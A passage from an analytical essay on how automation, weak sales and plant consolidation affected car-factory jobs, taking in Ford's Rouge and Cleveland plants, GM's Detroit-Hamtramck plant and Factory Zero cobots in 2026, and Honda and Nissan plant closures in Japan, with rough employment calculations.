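Neither gives a source for the numbers. They probably come from the historian Thomas Sugrue. MotorCities recommends his essay on the decline of Detroit's factories, and his book *The Origins of the Urban Crisis* (1996) covers the same events. It is unclear whether the numbers began as a Ford payroll count or a union estimate, but they are at least plausible. An employers' survey found 98,939 workers at the Rouge just before the 1929 crash, and Koscielski puts the active membership of Local 600, the United Auto Workers branch there, at 32,278 in 1965.

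The Rouge lost 31,000 workers between 1945 and 1954. Three rough calculations give an idea of how many of those posts automation could have removed:

| Assumption | Posts removed | Share of the fall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only block machining saved labour, at 4,500 engines a day | 280 | 1 |
| All the jobs Ford automated away in 1951–53 were at the Rouge | 4,185 | 13.5 |
| The whole engine plant saved labour at the same rate as the block line | 8,300 | 27 |

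The first estimate multiplies the 29.6 minutes saved on each block by the highest daily output planned for Cleveland, which gives about 2,200 hours saved a day, or 280 eight-hour shifts. The second uses Rise Up Detroit's count of jobs that Ford eliminated through automation, which may include other plants and other kinds of work. The third starts from the 4,500 people who worked at the first Cleveland engine plant in the 1970s. If automation had cut labour by 65 per cent throughout the plant, the old methods would have needed about 12,800 people, or 8,300 more. This third estimate is probably too high, because the 65 per cent comes from comparing 117 and 41 workers in block machining, the kind of work that transfer machines did best.

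On the third assumption, the other 4,500 engine jobs moved to Ohio, which accounts for a further 15 per cent of the Rouge's loss. That leaves about 18,000 lost jobs, more than half of the total, due to other causes. These include the end of wartime production and the transfer of casting work to a foundry that Ford built beside the Cleveland engine plant.

The effect of the war is hard to measure. Ford had converted its factories to military work, so 1945 is an awkward starting year. A headcount from about 1948, when the Rouge was making cars again but the Cleveland plant had not opened, would separate the effect of demobilisation from what came later. The figure of 85,000 was not necessarily a purely wartime level, since the Rouge had employed even more people in 1929, during peacetime.

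Union membership also suggests that work moved away from the Rouge. MotorCities reports that Rouge workers made up 57 per cent of the union's members at Ford just after the war and 30 per cent a decade later. If Rouge membership matched the plant's headcounts of 85,000 and 54,000, membership at Ford's other plants rose from about 64,000 to 126,000, and total membership at the company rose by about a fifth. Ford was therefore probably adding workers overall while the Rouge shrank, so not all of the new jobs elsewhere had come from Dearborn.

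The Rouge lost another 24,000 workers between 1954 and 1960. Some of this loss coincided with a recession that lasted in Detroit from 1957 until mid-1960. Car production fell by 30 per cent in the first year. The industry's output had fully recovered by the mid-1960s, but Local 600 still had only about 32,000 active members in 1965. Most of the jobs lost after 1954 had not come back with demand, so weak sales were not the main cause of the lasting loss. Automation, relocation and purchases from outside suppliers could all have contributed, but the available figures don't separate their effects.

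The transfer of engine and foundry work especially harmed Black workers, because many of them worked in those units. Across Detroit's car industry, 19.7 per cent of Black workers were unemployed in 1960, compared with 5.8 per cent of white workers. Rise Up Detroit attributes part of the difference to seniority. Many plants had kept Black workers out until the 1940s, so they were often the first to be laid off.

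### Brook Park grows, then shrinks

Brook Park gained many of the jobs that Dearborn lost. Ford added a second engine plant there in 1955, and by then the complex was the company's largest after the Rouge, according to Cleveland Historical's *Ford Engine Plant*. In the 1960s the complex employed more than 15,000 people, equal to about 27 per cent of the 55,000 jobs the Rouge lost between 1945 and 1960, although some of the work at Brook Park was new.

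| Period | People employed | Part of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | over 15,000 | Whole complex, including over 10,000 in the foundry |
| 1970s | about 4,500 | Engine Plant 1 |
| 1978 | 16,000 | Whole complex |
| 1980 | 11,000 | Whole complex |
| After the 2004 rebuild | over 800 | Engine Plant 1 |
| About 2009 | 250 | Engine Plant 1 |
| 2012 | about 1,600 | Engine Plant 1, the only one still operating |

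Case Western Reserve University's *FORD MOTOR CO* gives the figures for 1978 and 1980 and attributes the loss of 5,000 jobs in those two years to a recession in the car industry. The later decline had several causes. Ford began making most of its engine blocks from aluminium, and in 2010 it closed the iron foundry. A company in Mexico makes the few iron blocks that Ford still uses. The aluminium casting plant that Ford had opened at Brook Park in 2000 needed fewer workers than a traditional foundry. The second engine plant closed in 2012.

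Engine Plant 1 also became more productive. After Ford rebuilt it in 2004, Assembly Magazine reported a workforce of more than 800 and expected output of 325,000 engines a year at full production. One line could now build six engine models, which the original transfer machines could not have done. At its top rate of 4,000 engines a day, the 1970s plant would have made 960,000 engines in a 240-day year, or about 213 per worker, compared with about 400 at the rebuilt plant.

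Output per worker therefore nearly doubled, while total output fell by two-thirds. Even at the old level of productivity, making 325,000 engines would have taken only about 1,500 people, so the fall in output alone would have eliminated at least 3,000 of the 4,500 jobs. The comparison is rough, because the two plants made different engines and may have bought different parts from suppliers. Employment also varied with the product. Ford idled the plant in 2007, when it had 72 workers for a time, and Ford's *FACT SHEET* lists 250 employees after the plant began making a new V-6.

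### The 1955 hearings

Reuther used the block line to argue that the whole economy was in danger. He predicted that electronic controls would run entire factories and offices, and he wanted the government to plan for them. Without such planning, he warned, the country could drift into "mass unemployment and catastrophic depression."

Benjamin Fairless, chairman of U.S. Steel, replied the next day at a Chamber of Commerce meeting in Johnstown, Pennsylvania. He called such fears "just plain silly." He said the number of car workers had doubled in 14 years despite automation, and that manufacturing employment as a whole had risen by 73 per cent in 15 years. He added that the number of telephone operators rose by 79 per cent between 1940 and 1950, even as more people used dial phones.

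Reuther's figures and Fairless's are compatible. Reuther compared how many workers the old and new equipment needed to machine the same number of blocks. Fairless counted everyone in the industry over a period when output grew greatly. Car sales by US factories rose 3.7 times between 1946 and 1955 alone, according to Hounshell, while vehicles per worker rose 2.2 times. Because demand was growing faster than productivity, the industry could hire even as the Rouge cut jobs.

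They did disagree about the future, and neither had strong evidence for his view. A 65 per cent saving on one operation doesn't show that the economy will run short of work. Fairless said that employment had risen "chiefly because of mechanization, not in spite of it," but his figures show only that employment and mechanization had risen together. Starting from about 1940 also made the rise in employment look larger, since the country had not yet fully recovered from the Depression.

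D. J. Davis, Ford's vice-president for manufacturing, testified at the same hearings. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955) includes an unnamed witness's definition of automation as "the automatic handling of parts between progressive production processes." The witness was almost certainly Davis, because the committee describes the witness as a close associate of the man usually credited with the word, and Davis was the only witness from Ford, where Harder had coined it. The definition covers the Cleveland block line but excludes most of the electronic offices and factories that worried Reuther. The report includes no evidence from Davis about job losses at the Rouge.

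The subcommittee's hearings lasted nine days and included more than twenty witnesses. None opposed automation, including those from the unions. The subcommittee's findings partly supported both Reuther and Fairless. It expected a growing number of motorists to create more jobs for garage mechanics, salespeople and others who served them than were lost in car factories. But it warned against assuming that new industries would grow enough to absorb everyone displaced by machines, and it noted that high employment was making the adjustment easier than it would be in a recession.

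The subcommittee also recognised that new jobs in one place might do little for people in another. Older workers could find their skills obsolete, and automation could add to local unemployment. The subcommittee mentioned a claim that automation in Detroit meant unemployment in South Bend, Indiana. South Bend was the home of Studebaker, a smaller carmaker, so in this example one company's investment threatened jobs at a competitor.

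The subcommittee recommended no specific economic legislation. It asked companies to use savings from automation to pay for retraining and other costs of displacement. It also urged the government to improve the public employment service, help areas with persistent unemployment, and collect better statistics on productivity and changes in occupations.

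## General Motors at Detroit-Hamtramck: the robots of 1985 and the layoffs of 2026

Ford's transfer machines had cut the labour in an engine block by 65 per cent, and in the 1980s General Motors (GM) hoped that robots would also bring large savings at a new assembly plant on the border between Detroit and Hamtramck. A year after opening, the plant was running at about half its capacity and was less productive than many older factories. In 2026 the same site, now an electric-vehicle plant called Factory Zero, made headlines because GM had added about 50 robots while more than 1,000 laid-off workers were waiting to return. Poor sales explain nearly all of those layoffs, though the robots could reduce how many of the workers get their jobs back.

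### The plant of 1985

GM had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by the end of the decade, according to Assembly Magazine. Tuck School of Business' *Why Smart Executives Fail* quotes a recollection of the period: "In those days, the question was 'how many robots do you have?'" Detroit-Hamtramck had 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles (driverless carts that move material around a factory). The plant cost $500 million, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*.

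*Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (Los Angeles Times, September 1985) reported that GM planned to employ 4,500 people at Detroit-Hamtramck and build 60 luxury cars an hour. About 3,000 people worked at the plant at the time, and it was a few weeks away from full production on one shift. The newspaper expected the final workforce to be somewhat smaller than GM had first promised because the company was using more robots.

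The plant replaced Cadillac's old Clark Avenue factory, GM's only other assembly plant in the city, so its 4,500 jobs were not a net gain for Detroit. To keep the work from going to the suburbs or the South, the city bought 1,500 homes, businesses and churches in the Poletown neighbourhood and moved 3,400 people to clear the land.

The new equipment was unreliable. The University of Texas' *Results* describes robots that smashed cars, damaged each other, fitted the wrong parts and sprayed paint everywhere. The guided vehicles often broke down. The monitoring computers produced more data than workers could read, so nobody could adjust the robots in time. The car-industry analyst Maryann Keller saw production lines stop for hours while technicians debugged software, according to IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (1991).

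Stoppages are expensive because the company still has to pay the people on the line. If GM intended to run two eight-hour shifts, it planned for 4,500 people to build 960 cars a day, or 37.5 hours of work per car. A year after opening, the plant was running at half capacity. At 480 cars a day, each car would take 50 hours of work with the 3,000 workers of September 1985, or 75 hours with the full 4,500.

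Late in 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that GM's two newest assembly plants, one in Detroit and one in the suburbs, had substantially more workers and lower productivity than many of its US competitors' older factories. GM's chairman, Roger Smith, conceded that "the software has been a problem." The company dropped a plan to build its next family cars on guided vehicles that would carry each body between independent work stations, and went back to a conventional line.

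Detroit-Hamtramck did improve. Its manager, Larry Tibbitts, told IndustryWeek that simply removing the unproved and misapplied technology had raised production and efficiency, although he didn't consider this the main reason for the plant's progress. There, at least, removing automation increased output per worker.

### What NUMMI did differently

GM had a more productive plant in California with much less advanced equipment. New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI) was a joint venture in which Toyota managed an old GM factory in Fremont. It built the Chevrolet Nova, which was based on the Toyota Corolla. The Christian Science Monitor reported that NUMMI had the highest productivity and quality of any GM plant in the country. The University of Texas's *Failure Reasons* puts its productivity only level with that of GM's high-tech factories, which would still mean that Toyota matched them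 without comparable automation.

Toyota changed how people worked. Its managers simplified job classifications so that each worker could do a wider range of tasks, organised workers into teams, and gave them more power to stop the line when they found a problem. Stopping the line immediately reduces output, but it can keep the same fault out of the next hundred cars.

A study of car plants around the world, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measured how much labour NUMMI saved. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), Womack, Jones and Roos report these figures for assembly plants in 1986 and 1987:

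| Plant | Hours of work per car |
|---|---|
| Toyota, Takaoka, Japan | 16 |
| NUMMI, California | 19 |
| GM, Framingham, Massachusetts | 31 |

The researchers adjusted for differences in the cars, since a Corolla takes less labour to build than a Cadillac, and in the range of work each plant did. The table's figures therefore can't be compared with the 37.5 hours planned for Detroit-Hamtramck, which is an unadjusted figure for everyone at the site.

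Framingham was a conventional plant, so the 12-hour gap between it and NUMMI suggests a difference in management rather than in robots. Toyota had also designed the Corolla to be easy to build, which probably contributed. Across the MIT sample, automation accounted for about a third of the difference in productivity between plants. More automated plants tended to need fewer hours per car, but a company could buy robots and still not reduce its hours.

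Failed automation may keep more people on the line for a while, but it doesn't make their jobs secure. GM lost $338.5 million on its US new-car business in the third quarter of 1986, and the loss hastened its plans to close 11 factories. Its share of the US market fell from 46 per cent in 1980 to 35 per cent in 1989. The robots were only one reason for that decline, but buying equipment that didn't work left GM with less money for better cars or lower prices.

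### From Detroit-Hamtramck to Factory Zero

By early 2019 GM was planning to close the plant, which then had nearly 1,600 workers, according to Michigan Public's *GM to add 1,000 workers to Flint Assembly Plant* (2019). That was about a third of the number planned in 1985. At the same time, GM was hiring 1,000 people in Flint, about an hour away, to build heavy-duty trucks.

WWJ's *GM's Factory Zero is idle again* reports that GM kept the Detroit site after all and spent $2.2 billion converting it to build electric vehicles. It reopened in 2021 as Factory Zero and builds large vehicles: the GMC Hummer and electric versions of the Chevrolet Silverado, GMC Sierra and Cadillac Escalade. The electric Escalade starts at about $130,000.

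The factory's troubles in 2025 and 2026 followed a sharp drop in demand:

| Date | Event | Workers affected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The $7,500 federal tax credit for buyers of electric vehicles expires | – |
| October 2025 | GM announces that it will cut one of the plant's two shifts | about 1,200 |
| 27 October to 24 November 2025 | GM stops production | – |
| 5 January 2026 | The shift cut takes effect | 1,140 to 1,200 |
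| 16 March 2026 | GM stops production again and sends the remaining shift home until 13 April | about 1,300 |
| June 2026 | News outlets report about 50 new robots | over 1,000 still laid off |

The layoff dates come from WardsAuto, and those of the autumn stoppage come from InsideEVs' *'I Just Hope We Can Bounce Back'*. The lower January figure is the number of hourly workers in GM's legally required notice to the state of Michigan, according to IBTimes UK's *GM's 'Factory of the Future' Cuts to Half Capacity*.

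The new robots, made by the Japanese company Fanuc, are collaborative robots, or cobots, which can work beside people without a safety cage. According to Carscoops' *GM Added 50 Robots To A Plant Where It Just Laid Off*, they attach body panels and other parts to the vehicles, so they do part of the assembly work that carmakers have found hardest to automate. GM is also testing an artificial-intelligence system in the body shop that checks every weld. Inspectors used to check four parts per shift by hand, according to Weber (2026), *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City*. The system does far more checking than the inspectors did, so it may not have replaced many of them.

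News reports disagree about who was still out of work in June. Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026) states that GM had not recalled any of the people it sent home in March. IBTimes UK's *GM Cancels Next-Gen Electric Trucks as 1,300 Laid-Off Workers Return* reports that all 1,300 had gone back in the spring. The second account is more plausible because the 1,300 were the plant's entire remaining shift, and without them hardly anyone would have been there to work beside the cobots. The people still out of work in June were therefore probably those who lost their jobs in January.

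### The union, GM and ITIF

James Cotton, president of the plant's United Auto Workers (UAW) branch, Local 22, told Crain's Detroit Business that if robots are the wave of the future, "they're taking away jobs from people." He argued that GM could have brought back some of his members instead of installing the cobots. The union has filed grievances under its contract and raised safety concerns after at least one cobot reportedly malfunctioned, according to Hoodline's *Robots Roll Into GM's Factory Zero as Laid-Off Detroit Workers Boil* (2026).

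In June, Cotton objected mainly to GM adding machines while his members were waiting to be recalled, which is a narrower complaint than many of the headlines suggested. The union had attributed the January layoffs to changes in demand for electric vehicles, as Burke (2026) reported at the time in *GM cuts more than 1,100 jobs at Detroit-area EV plant*. In the spring, Cotton blamed the end of the tax credit and the Trump administration's weaker rules on exhaust emissions.

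GM says that poor sales alone caused the job cuts and that the robots played no part, according to Audacy's *GM lays off 1K workers, adds 50 robots*. Its spokesman, Kevin Kelly, described the cobots as a way to improve safety and ergonomics while "keeping our operations flexible and competitive." Carmakers usually become more competitive partly by using less labour per car, so Kelly's explanation doesn't rule out some job losses from the cobots.

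The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours automation, replied to the union's criticism in *No, 50 Robots Didn't Replace 1,000 General Motors Workers*. ITIF argues that weak demand caused the layoffs, that the cobots do only one of the plant's many tasks, and that workers who lose their jobs to automation usually find others.

The first argument is strong, and the plant's output figures support it. The second shows that 50 cobots could not have done the work of 1,000 people, but the cobots may still have replaced some workers. If one person spends a whole shift bolting on panels, automating that task can eliminate that person's job. If the task takes up only half of several people's time, managers can still divide the remaining work among fewer of them.

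ITIF also cites a Canadian electronics company where cobots raised output per employee by 50 per cent. If its sales had stayed the same, the company would have needed a third fewer people (1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67), whereas at Factory Zero output was falling.

The third argument concerns the wider economy, where ITIF assumes that displaced workers will move into new jobs reasonably smoothly. New jobs elsewhere would not restore those lost at Factory Zero. Testing ITIF's assumption requires studies of whole regions rather than of one plant.

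### How many posts could 50 cobots replace?

If each cobot takes over one post on every shift, 50 cobots would replace 50 people with one shift and 100 with two. This is an upper estimate, and the real number is probably lower, because GM describes the cobots as assisting workers, and a cobot that holds a heavy part while a person fastens it may not remove any posts. The estimate also ignores any technicians GM needs to look after the machines.

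For comparison, the last row of the table below uses Acemoglu and Restrepo's local estimate of six jobs lost per robot, which is far too high for the plant alone because it also counts jobs lost in shops and services.

| Assumption | Posts lost | Share of the 1,300 laid off in March (%) | Share of the 1,140 laid off in January (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post per cobot, one shift | 50 | 4 | 4 |
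| One post per cobot, two shifts | 100 | 8 | 9 |
| Six jobs per cobot | 300 | 23 | 26 |

To replace 1,000 workers, each cobot would have to do the work of 20 people on a single shift, or 10 people on each of two shifts. No machine that fits panels at one point on an assembly line could do that.

### Weak sales or automation?

The break-even rule can help distinguish the effects of automation from those of a fall in demand, even without knowing what each robot does. If demand falls and the technology stays the same, headcount and output should fall by about the same proportion. If automation is also removing jobs, headcount should fall by more than output, raising output per worker.

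In January GM cut the plant's output by about 50 per cent, according to Reuters in NTD's *GM Idles Detroit EV Plant, Temporarily Laying Off 1,300 Workers*. The workforce fell by 48 per cent, from about 2,500 to 1,300. Output per worker therefore stayed about the same or fell slightly (0.50 ÷ 0.52 = 0.96), as one would expect if GM removed one of two similar shifts.

Bloomberg's *GM Temporarily Cuts 5,500 Workers Amid EV Pressure* (2025) reported that GM had furloughed 3,400 people at Factory Zero and expected to bring back about 2,200 in January. It's unclear why this is 900 more than the 1,300 in later reports. On Bloomberg's figures the workforce shrank by only 35 per cent, so output per worker also fell, by nearly a quarter.

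This test can detect only large effects, because the 50 per cent figure is round and probably describes planned output. If automation had removed 50 of 2,500 posts, the 2 per cent difference would be too small to show up in these figures. A loss of 1,000 posts before the shift cut would be obvious, because the plant would then have needed 1,500 people at full output and only 750 at half output, not 1,300.

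The timing also suggests that weak demand led to the cuts. GM announced the shift cut less than a month after the tax credit expired, and the cut took effect five months before the reports of the cobots. This order isn't conclusive, because a company can cut its workforce before machines it has ordered arrive. But the March layoff is much harder to explain that way. Replacing some of the workers on a line with robots gives a company no reason to stop the whole line, and GM sent home everyone on the remaining shift and built nothing for four weeks.

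In the first quarter of 2026, GM sold only about 1,400 electric Silverados, 1,300 Sierras, 1,600 Hummers and 1,400 Escalades, according to IBTimes UK. At the 60 cars an hour planned for the 1985 plant, building all 5,700 would take 95 hours, or about 12 eight-hour shifts. The rebuilt plant may run much more slowly, and GM may have built some vehicles for stock or export. Still, such low sales help explain why the plant didn't need two shifts.

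Layoffs also spread to sites that the cobots at Factory Zero could not have affected directly. GM's battery joint venture laid off 1,550 workers temporarily and another 550 indefinitely in Ohio and Tennessee. A parts supplier in Hazel Park, Michigan, cut 143 jobs, and another closed its Auburn Hills plant, cutting 200. A shortage of orders for electric vehicles would explain the layoffs at all of these sites and in Detroit, whereas new machines in Detroit would explain at most some of the layoffs there.

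While Factory Zero stood idle, GM announced that it would add a working day each week at Flint from June to build more heavy-duty petrol and diesel trucks, Just Auto reported. As in 2019, the company needed more labour at one Michigan plant and less at another. A worker who could transfer to Flint might stay employed by GM, but that would not restore the headcount in Detroit.

### What the cobots could do to a recall

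Even if the cobots caused none of the layoffs, they could affect how many people GM brings back. If sales recovered enough for GM to fully restore the second shift, without the cobots it would recall the roughly 1,140 workers it laid off in January. If each cobot removes one post per shift, the plant needs 100 fewer people across the two shifts. GM could move the 50 it no longer needs on the first shift to the second and recall only about 1,040.

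If GM keeps running one shift, at most 50 jobs are at stake. Cotton may therefore be right that the company could have recalled some members instead of installing robots, but this would apply to dozens of people rather than the more than 1,000 who were still laid off. The best evidence would be a count of the people working at the same stations before and after the cobots arrived, with the line running at the same speed. If the number hasn't changed, GM's description of the cobots as assistants is accurate.

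The number of lost jobs attributed to the cobots depends on the order of the calculation, as it did with the robots and sales slump at the invented plant. Counting the cobots before the shift cut gives 100 lost jobs, and counting them afterwards gives 50. The layoffs are much larger than either number, so the choice makes little difference to the overall explanation, but it matters to the people near the end of the recall list.

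By the autumn of 2026, a full recall of the laid-off workers looked unlikely. In April, Crain's Detroit Business reported that GM had shelved the next generation of the trucks Factory Zero builds, which had been due in 2028. People familiar with the plans did not expect them before 2030. GM sold 25,472 electric vehicles in the United States in the third quarter, 62 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to Dnistran's *GM Is Closing Its Detroit EV Battery Plant*. Buyers had rushed to get the tax credit before it expired in the earlier quarter, so the comparison exaggerates the underlying decline.

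In October GM also confirmed that it would close its Brownstown battery plant near Detroit, where employment had already fallen from about 300 to fewer than a dozen. On the same day it authorised $20 billion of share buybacks, according to *General Motors announces $20 billion share buyback for Wall Street* (2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, which is highly critical of both GM and the union. GM's profits suggest that it could have afforded to keep more workers, but they don't change how much work there was at Factory Zero.

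News coverage up to late October reported neither a recall of the January group nor a decision on the grievances. The union's contract with GM has a passage on introducing advanced technology, and Marick Masters, the Wayne State business professor, told Crain's that the union will have to deal with that language more forcefully. The union's next national negotiations are due in 2028, when the cobots will have been on the line for about two years. Hyundai's workers at Ulsan in South Korea, by contrast, are bargaining over humanoid robots before the machines arrive.

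## Honda and Nissan move one plant's work into another

GM responded to weak orders at Factory Zero by cutting a shift. A company with several plants can instead turn to plant consolidation, moving the work of two or more plants into fewer. Honda moved car production from Sayama to Yorii, a newer plant in the same prefecture. Nissan plans to stop building cars at Oppama, south of Tokyo, by March 2028 and move the work to the island of Kyushu. Surplus capacity explains both decisions better than automation does, although Honda probably chose to keep Yorii partly because of its newer technology.

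### How higher productivity can close a plant

A car plant needs some people however few cars it makes, including security guards, fire crews and much of the management and maintenance staff. The rest of the workforce varies with output.

Imagine a company with two plants, A and B. Each builds 150,000 cars a year with 3,000 workers, of whom 600 are needed whatever the output. The company automates plant A and expands it to build all 300,000 cars, with 20 per cent less variable labour per car. It then closes plant B. Total sales stay the same, so plant A now needs:

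600 + 0.8 × (2 × 2,400) = 4,440 workers

| | Plant A | Plant B | Company | Cars per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Both plants automated and kept open | 2,520 | 2,520 | 5,040 | 60 |
| All work moved to A, no automation | 5,400 | 0 | 5,400 | 56 |
| All work moved to A, with automation | 4,440 | 0 | 4,440 | 68 |

Plant B loses 3,000 posts and plant A gains 1,440, so the company loses 1,560. Automation removes 960 of these. Closing plant B removes the other 600, because the company no longer needs a second set of guards, managers and other fixed staff. This split is the same whichever effect is calculated first, because automation saves only variable labour and the closure saves only fixed labour. At Factory Zero, the split between robots and weak sales does depend on the order.

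Plant A received robots and its employment rose by 48 per cent. A study of plant A alone would leave out the loss of every job at plant B, which received no robots.

Closing plant B cuts 600 more jobs than automating both plants would. It also saves the upkeep of a site and the price of a second set of machines. But the company has to pay to expand plant A and to move or compensate plant B's workers. It also then depends on a single site, the kind of risk Ford wanted to reduce when it moved engine work out of the Rouge.

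Consolidation also raises the sales needed to protect jobs. To employ all 6,000 people, the company would have to sell 375,000 cars a year with both plants automated and open, or about 422,000 with all production at plant A.

### Closing a plant because of surplus capacity

The same closure can happen without any new technology. Suppose the company's sales fall by half, to 150,000 cars, and it splits production evenly between the two plants. Each plant now needs 1,800 people, or 24 for every thousand cars instead of 20, because its 600 fixed workers are spread over fewer cars. If the company moves all production to plant A, it needs 3,000 people instead of 3,600 across both plants. The fall in sales removes 2,400 jobs, and the closure removes another 600.

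Plant B ends up with no jobs in either case, so the number of jobs lost there isn't evidence of the cause. A more useful comparison is between the closed plant's capacity and the capacity the company was already leaving idle. If the two are about equal, the company could have closed the plant without any rise in productivity.

Capacity utilisation, a plant's output as a share of what it could make, measures this slack. The figure depends on what a company assumes about shifts, overtime and stoppages. In its report on fiscal 2004, Nissan put the utilisation of its Japanese plants at 86 per cent, up from 54 per cent in 1999, and described this as "just about the maximum possible." Its current target is around 100 per cent, so it has probably changed how it counts capacity. Small differences in utilisation between companies or decades therefore mean little.

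### Honda: from Sayama to Yorii

Sayama opened in 1964 and could build 250,000 vehicles a year, according to a press report reposted by Auto Advisor Group (2017). It made larger models such as the Odyssey minivan and the Accord Hybrid. In October 2017, Honda (2017) announced that it would consolidate the plant's car production at Yorii by about March 2022. It planned to move some models to its Suzuka plant in central Japan instead.

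Honda's stated reason was the shift to electrified vehicles, which it wanted to build at the plant with its latest production technology. It also planned a demonstration line at Yorii, where staff from several countries would develop production methods for its factories worldwide. The announcement included no robot counts, headcounts or capacity figures.

News reports focused more on the Japanese market. Business Recorder's *Honda to cut Japanese production as domestic sales stagnate* (2017) put the cut in Honda's domestic capacity at about 24 per cent, and European Rubber Journal (2017) forecast that the closure would improve utilisation dramatically.

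Honda's output figures support that expectation. If Sayama's 250,000 cars were 24 per cent of domestic capacity, Honda could build about 1.04 million cars a year in Japan. It built 661,863 there in the first ten months of 2017, a pace of about 794,000 a year (Honda, 2017). Its Japanese plants were therefore running at about 76 per cent of capacity. The unused capacity, roughly 248,000 cars a year, was about the size of Sayama's, so the same output would fill the remaining plants if Sayama closed.

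Output in Japan at the time was 0.2 per cent higher than in the same months of 2016, while Honda's production abroad had risen 5.6 per cent, to 3.66 million. Honda had also added to its surplus capacity by opening the Yorii plant in 2013, and domestic sales then did not grow enough to keep both plants busy.

Technology may have determined which plant stayed open. When Yorii opened, Honda said that more efficient manufacturing had made assembly costs there 30 per cent lower than at Sayama, which is a strong reason to move production to Yorii rather than the other way round. But assembly costs can include energy, equipment and handling as well as wages, and a better factory layout can reduce them without robots. If the whole 30 per cent came from variable labour, automation at the invented company would remove 1,440 posts instead of 960, but there is no evidence that Honda saved that much labour.

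Surplus capacity explains the closure better than Yorii's efficiency does. Even if Yorii had been no more efficient than Sayama, Honda would have had about one plant too many in Japan, though it might have waited longer to close one because moving the cars would have saved less money. Yorii's lower costs help explain why Honda chose Sayama as the plant to close. The effect of the move to electrified cars is harder to judge. Honda wanted them to make up two-thirds of its global sales by 2030, and a newer plant may be easier to adapt, but if Honda had been selling enough cars, it could have built them at Yorii and kept petrol models at Sayama.

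Honda promised to transfer Sayama's workers, mainly to Yorii. In 2010, Honda had planned for Yorii to employ about 700 people at start-up, so the transfers could have made its workforce much larger. The European Rubber Journal noted that closures are rare in Japan, where the government presses companies to preserve jobs. Honda could still cut jobs later by not replacing workers who leave. Measuring the net job loss would require headcounts for both plants before and after the move.

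According to Honda's *About Sayama Plant*, Sayama still makes some pressed, welded and plastic parts, but Honda has built the cars at Yorii and the nearby Ogawa engine plant since 2022.

### Nissan: from Oppama to Kyushu

Nissan is closing Oppama in much worse circumstances. The plant opened in 1961 and has built more than 17.8 million vehicles. In July 2025, Nissan (2025) announced that car production there would end in March 2028, at the end of fiscal 2027. The plant's current models, the Note and Note Aura compact cars, will move to Nissan Motor Kyushu, a subsidiary about 800 kilometres away in Fukuoka Prefecture.

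Chiang and Li, in *Nissan shifts production of its Kicks SUV to Japan*, cite the newspaper Nikkei for Oppama's capacity of 240,000 cars a year and utilisation of about 40 per cent. That implies output of about 96,000 cars a year, half of the 192,000 the plant needed to break even. Utilisation was low partly because sales had been sluggish and partly because Nissan had moved production of the Leaf electric car to its Tochigi plant, north of Tokyo, in spring 2025. Nissan planned to build the Kicks, a small SUV, at Oppama to use some of the spare capacity.

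The closure is part of a recovery plan called Re:Nissan. Outside China, Nissan wants to cut its capacity from 3.5 million vehicles a year to 2.5 million, and it has been considering going from 17 plants to 10. It made about 2.24 million vehicles outside China in the year to March 2026 (Nissan, 2026). That is 64 per cent of the old capacity and 90 per cent of the new one, so even after the closures Nissan would miss its target of using around 100 per cent of its capacity unless sales recovered.

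Nissan's Japanese plants had a similar problem. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, put their utilisation at about 60 per cent in 2025. Nissan expected that ending production at Oppama and at Shonan, a plant run by its subsidiary Nissan Shatai, would raise utilisation to 100 per cent and cut domestic production costs by 15 per cent. It had built about 641,000 vehicles in Japan in the year to March 2025. If that was 60 per cent of capacity, the plants could have built about 430,000 more, far more than Oppama's entire capacity. Nissan could therefore close Oppama without having to make its other plants more productive.

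Weak sales had created much of this surplus. The Japanese business magazine FACTA reports that Nissan made net losses of 670.9 billion yen in the year to March 2025 and 533.1 billion the year after, and attributes them largely to excess capacity caused by poor sales (*輸出王者「奇瑞汽車（チェリー）」に塩を送る「日産」*, 2026). The decline continued after Nissan announced the closure. Its production in Japan fell 13 per cent in the year to March 2026, to about 558,000 vehicles. Its global sales fell 8 per cent in the first seven months of 2026 (Leggett, *Nissan's global sales fall 16% in July*, 2026).

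### Whether automation played a part

Nissan said it chose Kyushu for its production capacity, cost efficiency and investment potential. It did not mention automation. The cost efficiency could come from better machinery, but it could also come from lower wages, lower supplier prices or running one site instead of two.

Nissan's earlier plans also give little support to the idea that it chose Kyushu because of the plant's robots. According to S&P Global, under a previous business plan, The Arc, Nissan intended to introduce its Intelligent Factory, a more automated production system, at both Oppama and Kyushu between fiscal 2026 and 2030.

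Under the same plan, Kyushu and Tochigi were due to adopt EV36Zero, a production approach that Nissan was developing at Sunderland in England, but Oppama was not. Nissan also expected modular manufacturing of electric cars to shorten the line and cut production time per vehicle by 20 per cent. That figure measures how long a car takes to build, not the hours of labour that go into it, so it isn't directly comparable with the similar saving at the invented company. And because the Note is a hybrid, savings designed for battery-electric cars may not apply to it.

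The available evidence therefore doesn't show that automation drove the closure of Oppama. Automation might have made Kyushu somewhat more attractive, but Nissan had published no comparison of labour per car at the two plants, and its surplus capacity and losses were enough to explain why it wanted to close a plant.

### Why Tochigi survived

Low utilisation does not fully explain why Nissan chose Oppama, because Tochigi was emptier. The Asia Business Daily's *Nissan's EV Plant Operating Rate Plummets to 10% Amid Management Crisis* cites the newspaper Yomiuri for Tochigi's figures:

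| Plant | Capacity (cars a year) | Output | Utilisation (%) | Output needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppama, 2025 | 240,000 | about 96,000 | about 40 | 192,000 |
| Tochigi, 2025 | 190,000 | about 20,000 | about 10 | over 150,000 |

The comparison is approximate because Oppama's output is an annual rate based on its reported utilisation, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. Tochigi had built about 70,000 cars in 2024. The Asia Business Daily attributes the drop to weak Japanese demand for electric cars and to the timing of new versions of two electric models, the Leaf and the Ariya. The effect of the timing was temporary, and Nissan sold 12,016 Leafs in the first seven months of 2026, up from 2,297 a year earlier (Nissan, 2026).

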